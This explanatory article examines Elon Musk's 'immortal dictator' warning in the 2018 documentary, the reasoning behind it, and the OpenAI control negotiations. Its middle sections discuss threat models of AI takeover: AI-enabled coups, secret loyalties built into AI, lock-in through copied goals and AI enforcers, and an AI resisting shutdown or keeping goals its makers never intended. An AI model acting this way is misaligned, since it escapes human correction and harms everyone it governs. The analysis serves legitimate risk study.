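# Elon Musk's "immortal dictator" warning about AI in the 2018 documentary Do You Trust This Computer?

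## The 2018 documentary and what Musk said in it

In April 2018 Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, warned in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* that artificial intelligence could give the world "an immortal dictator". He said that an AI, unlike a human tyrant, would never die, so the people under its rule could never escape. The American director Chris Paine made the film, and Musk paid for the public to stream it free on its opening weekend. Musk had already helped found the AI laboratory OpenAI, and in 2023 he founded another, xAI.

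The warning is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, would only match humans across nearly all mental work. Musk's own term is "digital superintelligence". In the transcript of *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) published by The Film Collaborative, one of the film's distributors, he describes an AI that ends up "smarter than all humans on earth combined". Soon afterwards James Barrat, who wrote the book *Our Final Invention*, gives a looser definition, "anything smarter than us", which would include a machine only slightly smarter than a person.

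### The film and the people in it

Musk was himself involved in the AI industry. CleanTechnica's *“Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL.” Chris Paine's New Film On AI* (2018) credited him as head of Tesla and SpaceX, co-founder of OpenAI, and co-founder and chief executive of Neuralink, a company working on implants to connect brains to computers. He had left OpenAI's board two months before the premiere. Tesla was using machine learning to develop self-driving cars.

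Paine had made his name with *Who Killed the Electric Car?* (2006), about the rise and disappearance of General Motors' EV1. Brown's *Elon Musk Urges People to Watch Chris Paine's A.I. Movie* reports that Musk praised that film and that Paine's 2011 sequel, *Revenge of the Electric Car*, followed Musk's early years at Tesla. It is less clear how the two men first met. Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* says Paine had interviewed Musk for the first film. UKTN's *Elon Musk warns AI could become an ‘immortal dictator’* (2018) says they met in 2006, during the filming, but that is hard to reconcile with the finished film's premiere at the Sundance festival that January. The sequel shows that Musk had been one of Paine's subjects at least seven years before the 2018 documentary.

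The film runs 78 minutes, and its press kit, Papercut Films' *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), lists 26 cast members, so nobody speaks for long. Most of the film is about AI that already existed in 2018. A surgeon says he now does nearly all his hysterectomies with a robot and no longer remembers how to open a patient by hand. Other segments deal with job losses, the data that Google and Facebook collect, and the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market. One long segment covers Cambridge Analytica, the firm that claimed to steer voters with Facebook data, and another covers autonomous weapons. Superintelligence takes up part of the second half and the last few minutes.

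Besides Musk and Barrat, the speakers most worried about it are Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of the television series *Westworld*, gets a lot of screen time. He is worried too, but he argues that an AI would not have to be very clever to do enormous damage.

Some of the others in the film are calmer. GeekWire wrote that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, David Ferrucci, who led the development of IBM's quiz-winning Watson system, and Sebastian Thrun, a self-driving-car pioneer, seemed less afraid of a machine takeover. Horvitz, who lost several relatives in road accidents, says automation could almost eliminate such accidents. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects people to use AI to extend their own intelligence and to stop ageing. Scott Phoenix, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious,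 remarks that Watson does not understand what it is saying. The film is hardly a debate, though, because no one on screen argues that superintelligence is a fantasy or that people could keep it in check. Even Horvitz predicts machines "beyond human control" in about 65 years, and adds only that he is not sure worrying will help.

### Musk's statements, in the order of the film

Musk first explains that people improve Google's search engine by using it, and he compares a neural network, the kind of program behind most recent AI, to a simulation of the brain. His first warning comes about halfway through the film, just before the segment on weapons. He says the average person sees no killer robots in the street and so sees no problem, but "once they're going down the street, it is too late."

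The film turns to superintelligence at a private dinner of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human existence. Russell tells the guests that AI's current path "heads off a cliff". Paine then cuts to Musk, who is worried about DeepMind, a laboratory Google had bought some years earlier. Musk says it is "absolutely focused on creating digital super intelligence". In the film's most specific accusation, he says DeepMind's AI has administrator-level access to Google's servers so that it can save energy in the data centres, and that "a little software update" would let it take control of the whole Google system. He offers no evidence for this, and nobody from DeepMind appears in the film to respond. Permission to manage a building's energy use is also very different from permission to read everything on its servers, and Musk does not explain how an AI would get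 from one to the other.

Musk then says that humanity is "rapidly headed towards digital super intelligence that far exceeds any human", which he thinks is "very obvious". He doesn't argue for this in the footage Paine kept, but Russell and Tegmark do. Russell tells the story of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of ever getting useful energy out of atoms. The younger physicist Leo Szilard read this the next morning, was annoyed, and within months had worked out how to make a nuclear chain reaction. Russell says three or four breakthroughs of that size might be all that separates us from superintelligent machines. Tegmark adds that if it will take 20 years to learn how to keep AI beneficial, the work should start now.

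Musk makes his anthill comparison a little earlier in the film, before Russell discusses Rutherford. Russell sets it up by imagining an AI that pursues a cure for cancer in a way that conflicts with other things people care about. Musk then says that AI "doesn't have to be evil to destroy humanity". A capable AI with no concern for us only needs a goal that humanity happens to be in the way of. People who build a road over an anthill don't hate ants, but the ants die anyway. Musk never connects this with the different fate he describes at the end of the film, where the AI governs people instead of killing them as the road builders kill the ants.

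Musk's boldest line in the film, "We have five years," comes straight after Tegmark's remark about the 20 years. Musk does not say what is supposed to happen in that time. In the transcript, he next says that digital superintelligence will arrive in his lifetime, "one hundred percent", a far looser prediction, and the two sentences may well come from different parts of the interview. MaryAnn, in *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review*, took him to mean five years until computers exceed us and escape our control. That is the natural reading of the scene as Paine cut it, though it may not be what Musk meant. The five years, counted from the premiere, ended in April 2023.

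Musk gives two remedies. The first is for people to merge with AI, which he says they must do or be left behind. He says AI must not be "the Other" but "must be Us". Merging people with AI is more or less the purpose of Neuralink, although he does not name the company. This is the only point in the film where he hedges, saying he could be wrong and would welcome suggestions for a better path.

His second remedy leads into the film's last spoken words. The "least scary future" Musk can think of is one with "at least democratized AI", meaning AI spread widely enough that no company or small group holds it alone. If one company or a few people developed "god-like digital super intelligence", he says, "they can take over the world". He adds, "At least when there's an evil dictator, that human is going to die." An AI would live forever, he says, and "you would have an immortal dictator from which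 we could never escape." The film then ends with a montage, a card about an industry "with almost no regulations", and a dedication to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had also warned prominently about the dangers of AI and had died in March.

In this passage, Musk first describes the people who own a superintelligence taking over the world, but two sentences later the dictator is the AI itself. Owners are mortal, so his point about the dictator's immortality applies to them only if the AI carries on their rule or replaces them, and he does not say which he has in mind. Distributing AI widely is an obvious way to prevent rule by a small group of owners, but much less obviously a way to prevent rule by an AI acting on its own account. Musk also assumes that no one could remove such an AI from power.

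### The wording, and the date of the interview

The press printed the key sentence in three versions. *Elon Musk issues stark warning about artificial intelligence* (Holley, 2018) has "would never escape". *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) and GeekWire have "can never escape". Live Science has "could never escape", as does the distributor's transcript. The transcript dates from June 2018, two months after the premiere, so it may not match the April version of the film word for word, but it is the best authority available and "could" is the safest choice. All three versions mean that there is no way out, so the choice of verb matters little. For the line about taking over the world, Live Science printed "could" where the transcript has "can".

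Some of the paraphrases were less accurate. In Ducharme's summary, whoever develops the superintelligence becomes the immortal dictator, whereas in the film the dictator is the AI. UKTN said Musk described an AI "built by authoritarian governments" that outlasts every leader and party. In the passage, he mentions only a company or a small group, not governments. GeekWire gave Adolf Hitler as an example of a mortal tyrant, but Musk does not name him in the transcript.

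Neither the press kit nor the transcript gives a date for Musk's interview, so his "five years" has no certain starting point. He says Google acquired DeepMind "several years ago", and the purchase was in January 2014. He also mentions DeepMind's work on energy use in the data centres, which became public in July 2016, so he probably spoke between the middle of 2016 and early 2018. Editing took about a year, which makes the earlier part of that range somewhat more likely.

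### The free weekend

The film premiered on Thursday 5 April 2018 at the Monica Film Center in Santa Monica. That night its makers announced the free streaming, and BroadwayWorld carried the press release with a statement from Musk. He said he thought it was important for the film to reach a large audience, so he was paying for anyone in the world to watch it free that weekend. On Friday he told his Twitter followers, about 21 million by Brown's count, that nothing would affect humanity's future more than digital superintelligence, and gave them a link to the film. He also tweeted the line from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* that opens the film, "You are my creator, but I am your master", which Ducharme found opaque.

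Accounts differ on when the offer ended. According to the press release, it ran from Thursday midnight to Saturday midnight, but Musk's tweet promised "until Sunday night", and Live Science and GeekWire also reported Sunday. Sunday 8 April is more likely, since Musk was paying for the offer. By Monday the film cost $3.99 to rent, according to The Loop's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018).

The press release listed the film's own website as the place to stream it. Holley, relying on a Mashable report, wrote that Musk had paid for streaming on YouTube, and UKTN also named YouTube. The YouTube claim appears to be mistaken. The Loop noticed full copies on YouTube and suspected they were bootlegs.

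Musk's statement covers only the free weekend. The executive producers were Paine and Tiffany Asakawa, and the full credits published by The Film Collaborative list Musk only as a cast member. Credits do not always show who funded a film, but there is no sign that he paid for the production. His statement did not include the cost of the weekend, and there seems to be no reliable count of how many people watched.

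### Reception

Reviewers mostly found the film watchable but thin. The Los Angeles Times' *'Do You Trust This Computer?' lays out a scary case* (2018) called it "engaging and alarming — if not exactly in-depth" and "breezy to a fault", and said its interviewees had no time to get past the basics. The review also said the film's subject was probably the most important public issue of the time. Rotten Tomatoes, which collects reviews, counted 69% of 13 critics' reviews as favourable on its page *Do You Trust This Computer?*.

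The harshest review, Vice's *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing About AI*, criticized Paine for deferring to his guests. It complained that he had gathered the people best placed to prevent the future they described, but never asked what their own businesses were doing about it. The objection is fair and applies to Musk as much as to anyone. Nobody in the film asks him how OpenAI, which he co-founded, would keep advanced AI out of the hands of a small group while trying to build it, or what he means by democratizing it. MaryAnn similarly complained that Paine left out prominent people who disagreed with Musk, such as Google's Eric Schmidt.

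The film ends with Musk's warning about an immortal dictator. Nonfics noted that he gets the final word, but summarized it as a message that we should welcome our robot overlords in order to survive. That is a fair jab at his lines about merging with AI, which come a little earlier.

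## The argument that an AI ruler could never be removed

Musk's comments in the film combine three dangers: some people might use a superintelligence to rule everyone else, the superintelligence might become the ruler itself, or it might wipe out humanity incidentally, as road builders destroy an anthill in their way. Journalists disagreed about which he meant. Ducharme presented the developer as the dictator, while Live Science described a "network of millions of computers" in control of the world's economy and weapons, and treated the anthill comparison as part of the same scenario.

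The anthill needs no dictator. Extinction is permanent whether or not the AI survives it, so the AI's immortality adds nothing. Immortality matters only if somebody is left to rule, and then Musk's conclusion depends on five claims:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Whoever controls it, or the AI itself, can overpower everyone else.
3. Death is what frees people from tyrants.
4. An AI does not die.
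5. Nothing else would remove it.

### Whether anyone could take over

In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker rejected the first two claims. He called the concept of AGI "barely coherent" and wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build it. That was already wrong, since AGI was the goal of OpenAI and DeepMind. He also described the AI systems of the time as idiot savants, each useless outside its own task, a description that general-purpose models have made obsolete. Superintelligence is still a forecast, though a much less exotic one than in 2018.

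The usual terms for the takeover come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would count. He thought a breakthrough in AI could give one agency a decisive lead, which it could use to stop the others from catching up. He later called a lead that big a "decisive strategic advantage".

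A would-be ruler would need a very large lead in AI. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that a government would probably act against anyone who became even a quarter as powerful as itself. The ruler would therefore need an AI that could outgrow the US military before anyone noticed or responded. Leads have been short so far. Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) put the best freely downloadable models about six months behind the best private ones and said the gap had held for several years. If that is right, no company's public models can be more than about six months ahead of its nearest rival's. Six months could still be enough if AI began improving itself very quickly.

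Pinker's best-known objection is that being intelligent is not the same as wanting something. Evolution gave humans both intelligence and ambition, he argues, but engineers could build a system with only the intelligence. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes the same point. This is a good answer to the claim that an intelligent machine is bound to want power, but it doesn't apply to a person who wants power and has such a machine. It is also a weaker objection to rule by AI than it seems, because an AI with almost any long-term goal will be better able to achieve it if nobody can switch it off.

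Pinker adds that a brilliant AI would not misread its instructions so badly, because working out what people mean is part of intelligence. But by his own distinction, an AI could understand a wish without sharing it. Alexander had made this point three years earlier, arguing that an AI might work out that its makers never meant to give it a certain drive and keep the drive anyway.

Pinker's stronger argument is that, without human cooperation, an AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligence that designs a better chip for itself but then needs a factory, imported materials and huge amounts of energy to make it. Needing human cooperation is a serious obstacle for an AI acting against all of humanity, but a much smaller one if powerful people support it.

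Recent work mostly starts with the people who might use AI to take power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. The paper's summary notes that dictators today still need soldiers to fight and civil servants to govern, and those people can refuse. AI could remove that check by replacing them. According to Forethought's newsletter, the danger begins once AI beats top human experts in areas like weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, which falls well short of a "god-like" superintelligence. A leader could have an AI workforce loyal only to him, someone could build hidden loyalties into the AI, or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects, who have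 included Musk since he founded xAI.

A coup takes over only one country, though, and Musk was talking about the world. It would also leave humans in charge, at least at first. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that they might not stay in charge, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep it in check. This is speculation, but it explains how rule by Musk's small group could lead to rule by his AI dictator.

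### What a dictator's death changes

Musk assumes that a tyrant's death brings relief. The best support for this comes from the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In the extracts he posted as *What the Future Holds* on his blog, Bet On It, he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese go back to relatively normal lives. Caplan concludes that how long totalitarian rule lasts depends mainly on succession. He sees the great technological danger as "anything that helps solve the problem of succession", and a ruler who never dies would not need a successor.

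Most regimes manage the succession rather well, however. The political scientists Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, conclude that a leader's death in office rarely opens the way to regime change. They looked at all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and compared them with autocrats who lost power in other ways, such as coups, revolts and term limits. Their own summary, Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), gives these figures:

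| | Leader died in office | Leader left another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the change | 6% | 32% |
| If the regime fell: new autocracy | 70% | 54% |
| If the regime fell: democracy | 30% | 46% |

Together, the figures suggest that only about 4% of these deaths, or three out of 79, led to democracy by the following year. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute this to the surviving elite, who had chosen to back the old leader and would risk their own privileges by fighting over his job. Only 6% of regimes with strong institutions collapsed when the leader died. Regimes built around one man are more fragile, but only 22% of them collapsed. Frantz said in an interview, Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), that such regimes survive about 80% of the time.

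The comparison between the columns needs some care, because a coup or revolt is often an attempt to destroy the regime, while a leader's death from a heart attack is not. The end of a regime also does not necessarily bring freedom. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, find that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another.

Caplan's examples still show that a dictator's death can end his worst policies, even though it seldom brings down the system. Communist parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, so by this measure both regimes survived, but life changed enormously for the people living under them. People under an immortal ruler would lose the hope of such a change, which is a real loss, though smaller than the one Musk describes.

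Ending ageing might not prolong the average dictatorship by much, because most dictators lose power some other way first. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who estimated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a regime has a 5% chance of ending in any given year, and 2 of those 5 percentage points come from the leader's death. If the risk stays constant, the regime's expected life is 1 divided by the yearly risk:

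- With a mortal leader: 1 / 0.05 = 20 years.
- With an immortal leader: 1 / 0.03 = about 33 years.

The immortal leader's regime has about a 5% chance of lasting a century. For an expected life of 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to drop to 0.1%, which means the combined risk from wars, coups, revolts and everything else would have to be thirty times lower. Even then, the regime would have only slightly better than a one-in-three chance of lasting 1,000 years. For it never to fall, all the other risks would also have to drop almost to zero.

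### How an AI regime could last

Many of those other risks come from abroad. Bostrom points out that a badly run state can fall behind its competitors, other states may invade it, its people may leave, and better-run countries give reformers something to copy. A singleton would face none of these pressures because there would be no other independent states. He thought it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies could also prevent challenges from within. Caplan likewise worried about world government. He argues that as long as free countries exist, totalitarian states must either expose their future leaders to demoralizing outside influences or fall dangerously behind. In another post on Bet On It, he gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more, though he admitted that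 this involved a lot of guesswork.

Finnveden and colleagues give the fullest account of how AI could deal with the remaining threats. They examine lock-in, in which some feature of the world, such as a regime or its values, becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time. They argue that AGI, even without superintelligence, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. But they assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and they argue only that lock-in is possible, not that it is likely.

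The argument starts with the copying of goals. A human regime passes down its founders' wishes in speeches and documents, which each generation interprets differently. An AI regime could store an entire mind and consult a fresh copy of it whenever a new question arises.

Error correction keeps the copies accurate. In the simplest version, a computer stores each piece of data several times and uses the value that most copies share. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a million, and the error rate falls exponentially as copies are added. If the copies are also spread around the world, no single earthquake or assassin can destroy them all. This is the strongest argument that an AI does not die. The AI would still need electricity and replacement chips, so people or robots would have to keep the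 power stations and factories running.

Accurate storage doesn't guarantee stable goals, because an AI that governs has to keep learning, and what it learns might change them. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests resetting the systems often to a well-tested state and having less experienced copies check the more experienced ones. If that weren't enough, the regime could forbid certain lines of thought, or even halt technological progress.

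AI could also give a regime loyal enforcers. Coups tend to succeed when soldiers or police join in or stand aside, and AI enforcers that shared the regime's goals would do neither. There could be enough of them to watch every person individually. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together probably did at least as much computation as a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, which no government could afford for a whole population. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance could cost about $300 to $15,000 per person each year.

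Several things could still break such a regime. The biggest is a failure of alignment, the unsolved problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about storage and defence solid, but they are less certain about alignment and about preventing goals from drifting. Error correction fixes random faults, but it would also preserve a mistake that was there from the start. They are also unsure about cybersecurity, since a hack that would damage one country among many might bring down a government that runs everything. Over much longer periods, they worry about alien civilizations.

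Their case also fits a regime designed by people better than it fits Musk's AI dictator. It assumes that an AI's makers know how to give it the goals they want, and it leaves open whether a stable order could follow a takeover by an AI whose goals nobody intended. Copying itself would help such an AI preserve its goals. But if it wanted to build something smarter than itself, it would have to make sure that the new system shared those goals, much as a human dictator has to find a loyal successor. It could avoid this problem by never upgrading, which might work since it would have no rivals left to overtake it.

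### Democratized AI as a remedy

Musk's remedy is meant to prevent the takeover by giving many people similarly powerful AI, so that nobody gets a decisive lead. This was the reasoning behind OpenAI, whose co-founder Sam Altman predicted in 2015 that many AIs would hold back the occasional bad actor, much as the decent majority of people does now.

Alexander thought publishing AI research openly was a terrible idea. He imagined well-meaning people in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T parts and post the instructions to every household, though a slight mistake in building it would blow up half the world. In the AI version, a careful "Dr. Good" works out how to build a superintelligence but holds off until he has tested it. If he publishes what he knows, a "Dr. Amoral" can download it and skip the tests. Pinker's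 advice about building an all-powerful, tamper-proof computer was "Don't build one", but with open publication, it takes only one careless developer to ignore that advice and build it. Alexander accepted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. If it improves suddenly, there may be no time for a balance of power to form.

He worried too little about monopoly, though. He expected the government to break up any company that became too powerful, but that doesn't help if the head of government is the one seizing power. He also argued that even Google taking over the world would not be remotely as bad as extinction. If that rule could last forever, as Musk says, the two outcomes are much closer in severity.

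In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguishes two problems. The first is political, which is how to keep whoever has the AI from abusing it. Openness helps with this, and he quotes Musk on the benefits of giving AI to as many people as possible. The second is whether anyone can control the AI at all, and openness could make this harder by reducing the lead that developers have over their rivals. If making an AI safe takes six more months of work, or makes it run a hundred times slower, a developer with a big lead can accept that, but one with rivals close behind may not be able to.

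Having many AIs doesn't guarantee that humans will stay in charge of them, either. Bostrom observes that competition among modern humans did little to help the other hominid species that once lived alongside us. And if everyone builds on the same published code, every AI might have the same flaw.

Alexander has since changed his mind about part of this. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* he explains that in OpenAI's early days he and others expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone to become a leading developer. But the best models turned out to need enormous computing power to train. People who download an open-weights model, one whose trained parameters are public, can use it but mostly cannot improve on it. Alexander is now neutral on open weights. He expects criminals to use them for hacking, and governments to crack down once the damage is serious. If open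 models are safer because their users can't build the next generation, that same limit makes them a weaker check on the leading companies.

The case for openness has also changed. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they cannot inspect or change. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that safety comes from finding and correcting errors, which a large research community will do better than a few secretive laboratories. Both are good reasons to let more people examine AI, but neither answers Alexander's worry about the one developer who skips the tests.

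Chatham House, the London think tank, claims that only decentralizing and democratizing AI can reduce the concentration of power. Others propose less drastic measures. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders and check them for secret loyalties, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading shares in AGI companies widely around the world, under stronger corporate governance and government rules. That would spread the profits without giving Dr. Amoral the plans, but shareholders would still need a way to stop a chief executive who had an army of loyal AIs.

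## Musk's warnings and the fight over OpenAI, 2014 to early 2018

In 2012 Musk met Demis Hassabis, who gave him an early warning about AI. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind, then a small independent company in London, which Musk later feared more than any other company. According to *The control key* (2023), the two talked at the SpaceX factory, where Musk said a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats.

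Musk's best-known warnings of 2014 were about machines that escape control. On 3 August he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, also quotes a second tweet from that day, in which Musk hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and is not needed after that.

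On 24 October 2014, at an MIT aerospace symposium, Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He portrayed AI's developers as careless rather than tyrannical, comparing them to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon he summons. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reports that he also called for governments to start regulating AI, and said HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" next to what was possible.

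### Google and the founding of OpenAI

By 2015 Musk was also worried about who would build the machine, and Google was the most likely to do so. He had been close to its co-founder Larry Page, but they fell out over AI. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By his account, quoted in Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said Page then called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life.

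That is Musk's version, given about a decade later. In The New York Times's milder account, Page expected people to merge with intelligent machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete until the best one won. Musk still thought this would doom humanity, although he later proposed merging with AI as one of his own remedies.

Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk testified OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist". The dates make this doubtful. The Times placed the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after Musk had already agreed to the plan for OpenAI. His biographer Walter Isaacson dated it to 2013, which would fit Musk's story better, and the two men may have argued more than once.

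The plan came from Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message he sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

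On 24 June Altman proposed to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Although this first plan was meant to distribute AI, it left the hardest decisions, where the good of the world wasn't obvious, to five people: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all", but the five-man board never came about.

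OpenAI launched as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. "We want AI to be widespread," Musk told the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview that Slate Star Codex quoted. Musk had insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because a much smaller figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't give. He gave about $38 million. In July 2026 he conceded that trying to offset Google's dominance may have had the opposite effect, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

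Making AI "widespread" did not necessarily mean publishing the research. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk Alexander's essay against publishing AI research and asked for his counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher whom Musk had recruited from Google, told the team that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup". By the time he recommended democratized AI in the film, he had accepted that a laboratory could pursue it while keeping its methods secret, which leaves the public relying heavily on whoever runs the laboratory.

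Musk expressed his fear of DeepMind most strongly in private. In February 2016 he wrote to colleagues that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Three days later he told Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. He offered no evidence that DeepMind had such a philosophy. He also left it unclear whether the one mind was Hassabis's or the machine's, and the film has the same ambiguity.

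### Public warnings from 2016 to March 2018

Werner Herzog's documentary *Lo and Behold*, released in August 2016, includes Musk's clearest statement that people were the problem. In a clip that Fortune (2016) published, he says the biggest risk is not that AI will develop a will of its own but that it will "follow the will of people that establish its utility function", the formula for what the AI tries to maximize. His example is a fund manager who tells an AI only to maximize the value of a portfolio. The AI sells consumer stocks short, buys defence stocks and starts a war. The manager needn't want a war, so the example is much closer to Musk's anthill analogy than to a dictatorship. Musk says even a benign goal could end badly if nobody has thought it through.

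Musk brought up a dictator a month later, in an interview by Altman (2016), *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*. He said it would be very dangerous for one company or a few individuals to control advanced AI. Even if they meant well, "some evil dictator" might steal it, or a country might send its intelligence agency to take it. He recommended democratizing AI and linking it directly to human brains. If everyone who wanted could merge with AI, he said, nobody would have to worry about "some evil dictator AI because we are the AI, collectively". Altman called OpenAI a six-month-old company in the interview, so they probably recorded it around June 2016.

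There was a tension in this, because OpenAI had to build the dangerous technology before it could share it. According to a March 2017 Vanity Fair profile, excerpted by the blogger pbokelly (2017) in *Elon Musk’s Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse*, Musk believed it was better to reach "super-A.I." first and distribute it than to let technology or government elites hide it away, even when they were friends like Page.

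In the summer of 2017 Musk's public warnings were again about machines. On 15 July he told a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization. He wanted governments to regulate it before a disaster happened, and said people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street. He says nearly the same thing about killer robots in the film. On 11 August he tweeted that AI posed vastly more risk than North Korea, which was then testing missiles that could reach the United States.

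On 4 September, three days after Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, Musk tweeted that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that the AI itself might start the war if it decided a pre-emptive strike offered the best chance of winning.

At the South by Southwest festival on 11 March 2018, Musk dropped the word "potentially" from his earlier warning and called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He argued that nobody would let just anyone build nuclear warheads, so it was insane to have no regulator for AI. He did not explain how this argument fitted with his wish to spread AI widely.

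### The negotiation of 2017

Musk was negotiating for control of OpenAI while he was giving these warnings. The emails from those negotiations became public through a lawsuit he filed in 2024, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026). OpenAI (2024) published many of them with its own commentary.

The fight over OpenAI began with money. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many specialized AI training chips within one or two months. In July he estimated that building AGI would require up to $10 billion of hardware, far more than donors were giving. Musk said a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be now, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On the night of the North Korea tweet, after OpenAI's program beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, Musk told his co-founders it was "time to make the next step".

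Shivon Zilis carried messages between the two sides. She also appears in Paine's film, and Papercut Films billed her as an OpenAI director. On 28 August she reported that Brockman and Sutskever would accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years if he worked five to ten hours a week on the company. But they wanted an "ironclad" guarantee that no single person would end up with absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

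Talks continued anyway. Altman testified that Musk first suggested he should have 90% of the shares, according to CP24's *Musk wanted 90% of OpenAI, Altman says in high-stakes trial* (2026). Altman said the demand later softened but "always was a majority", according to a longer version of the report, Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*. By 4 September, the day of the world-war tweet, Zilis described Musk as fairly immovable on a stake of 50% to 60%. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

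Musk emailed Sutskever his plan for the board on 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to about 12 people, or 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". His four seats out of 16 would give him 25% influence, which he called his minimum comfort level. He wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against them.

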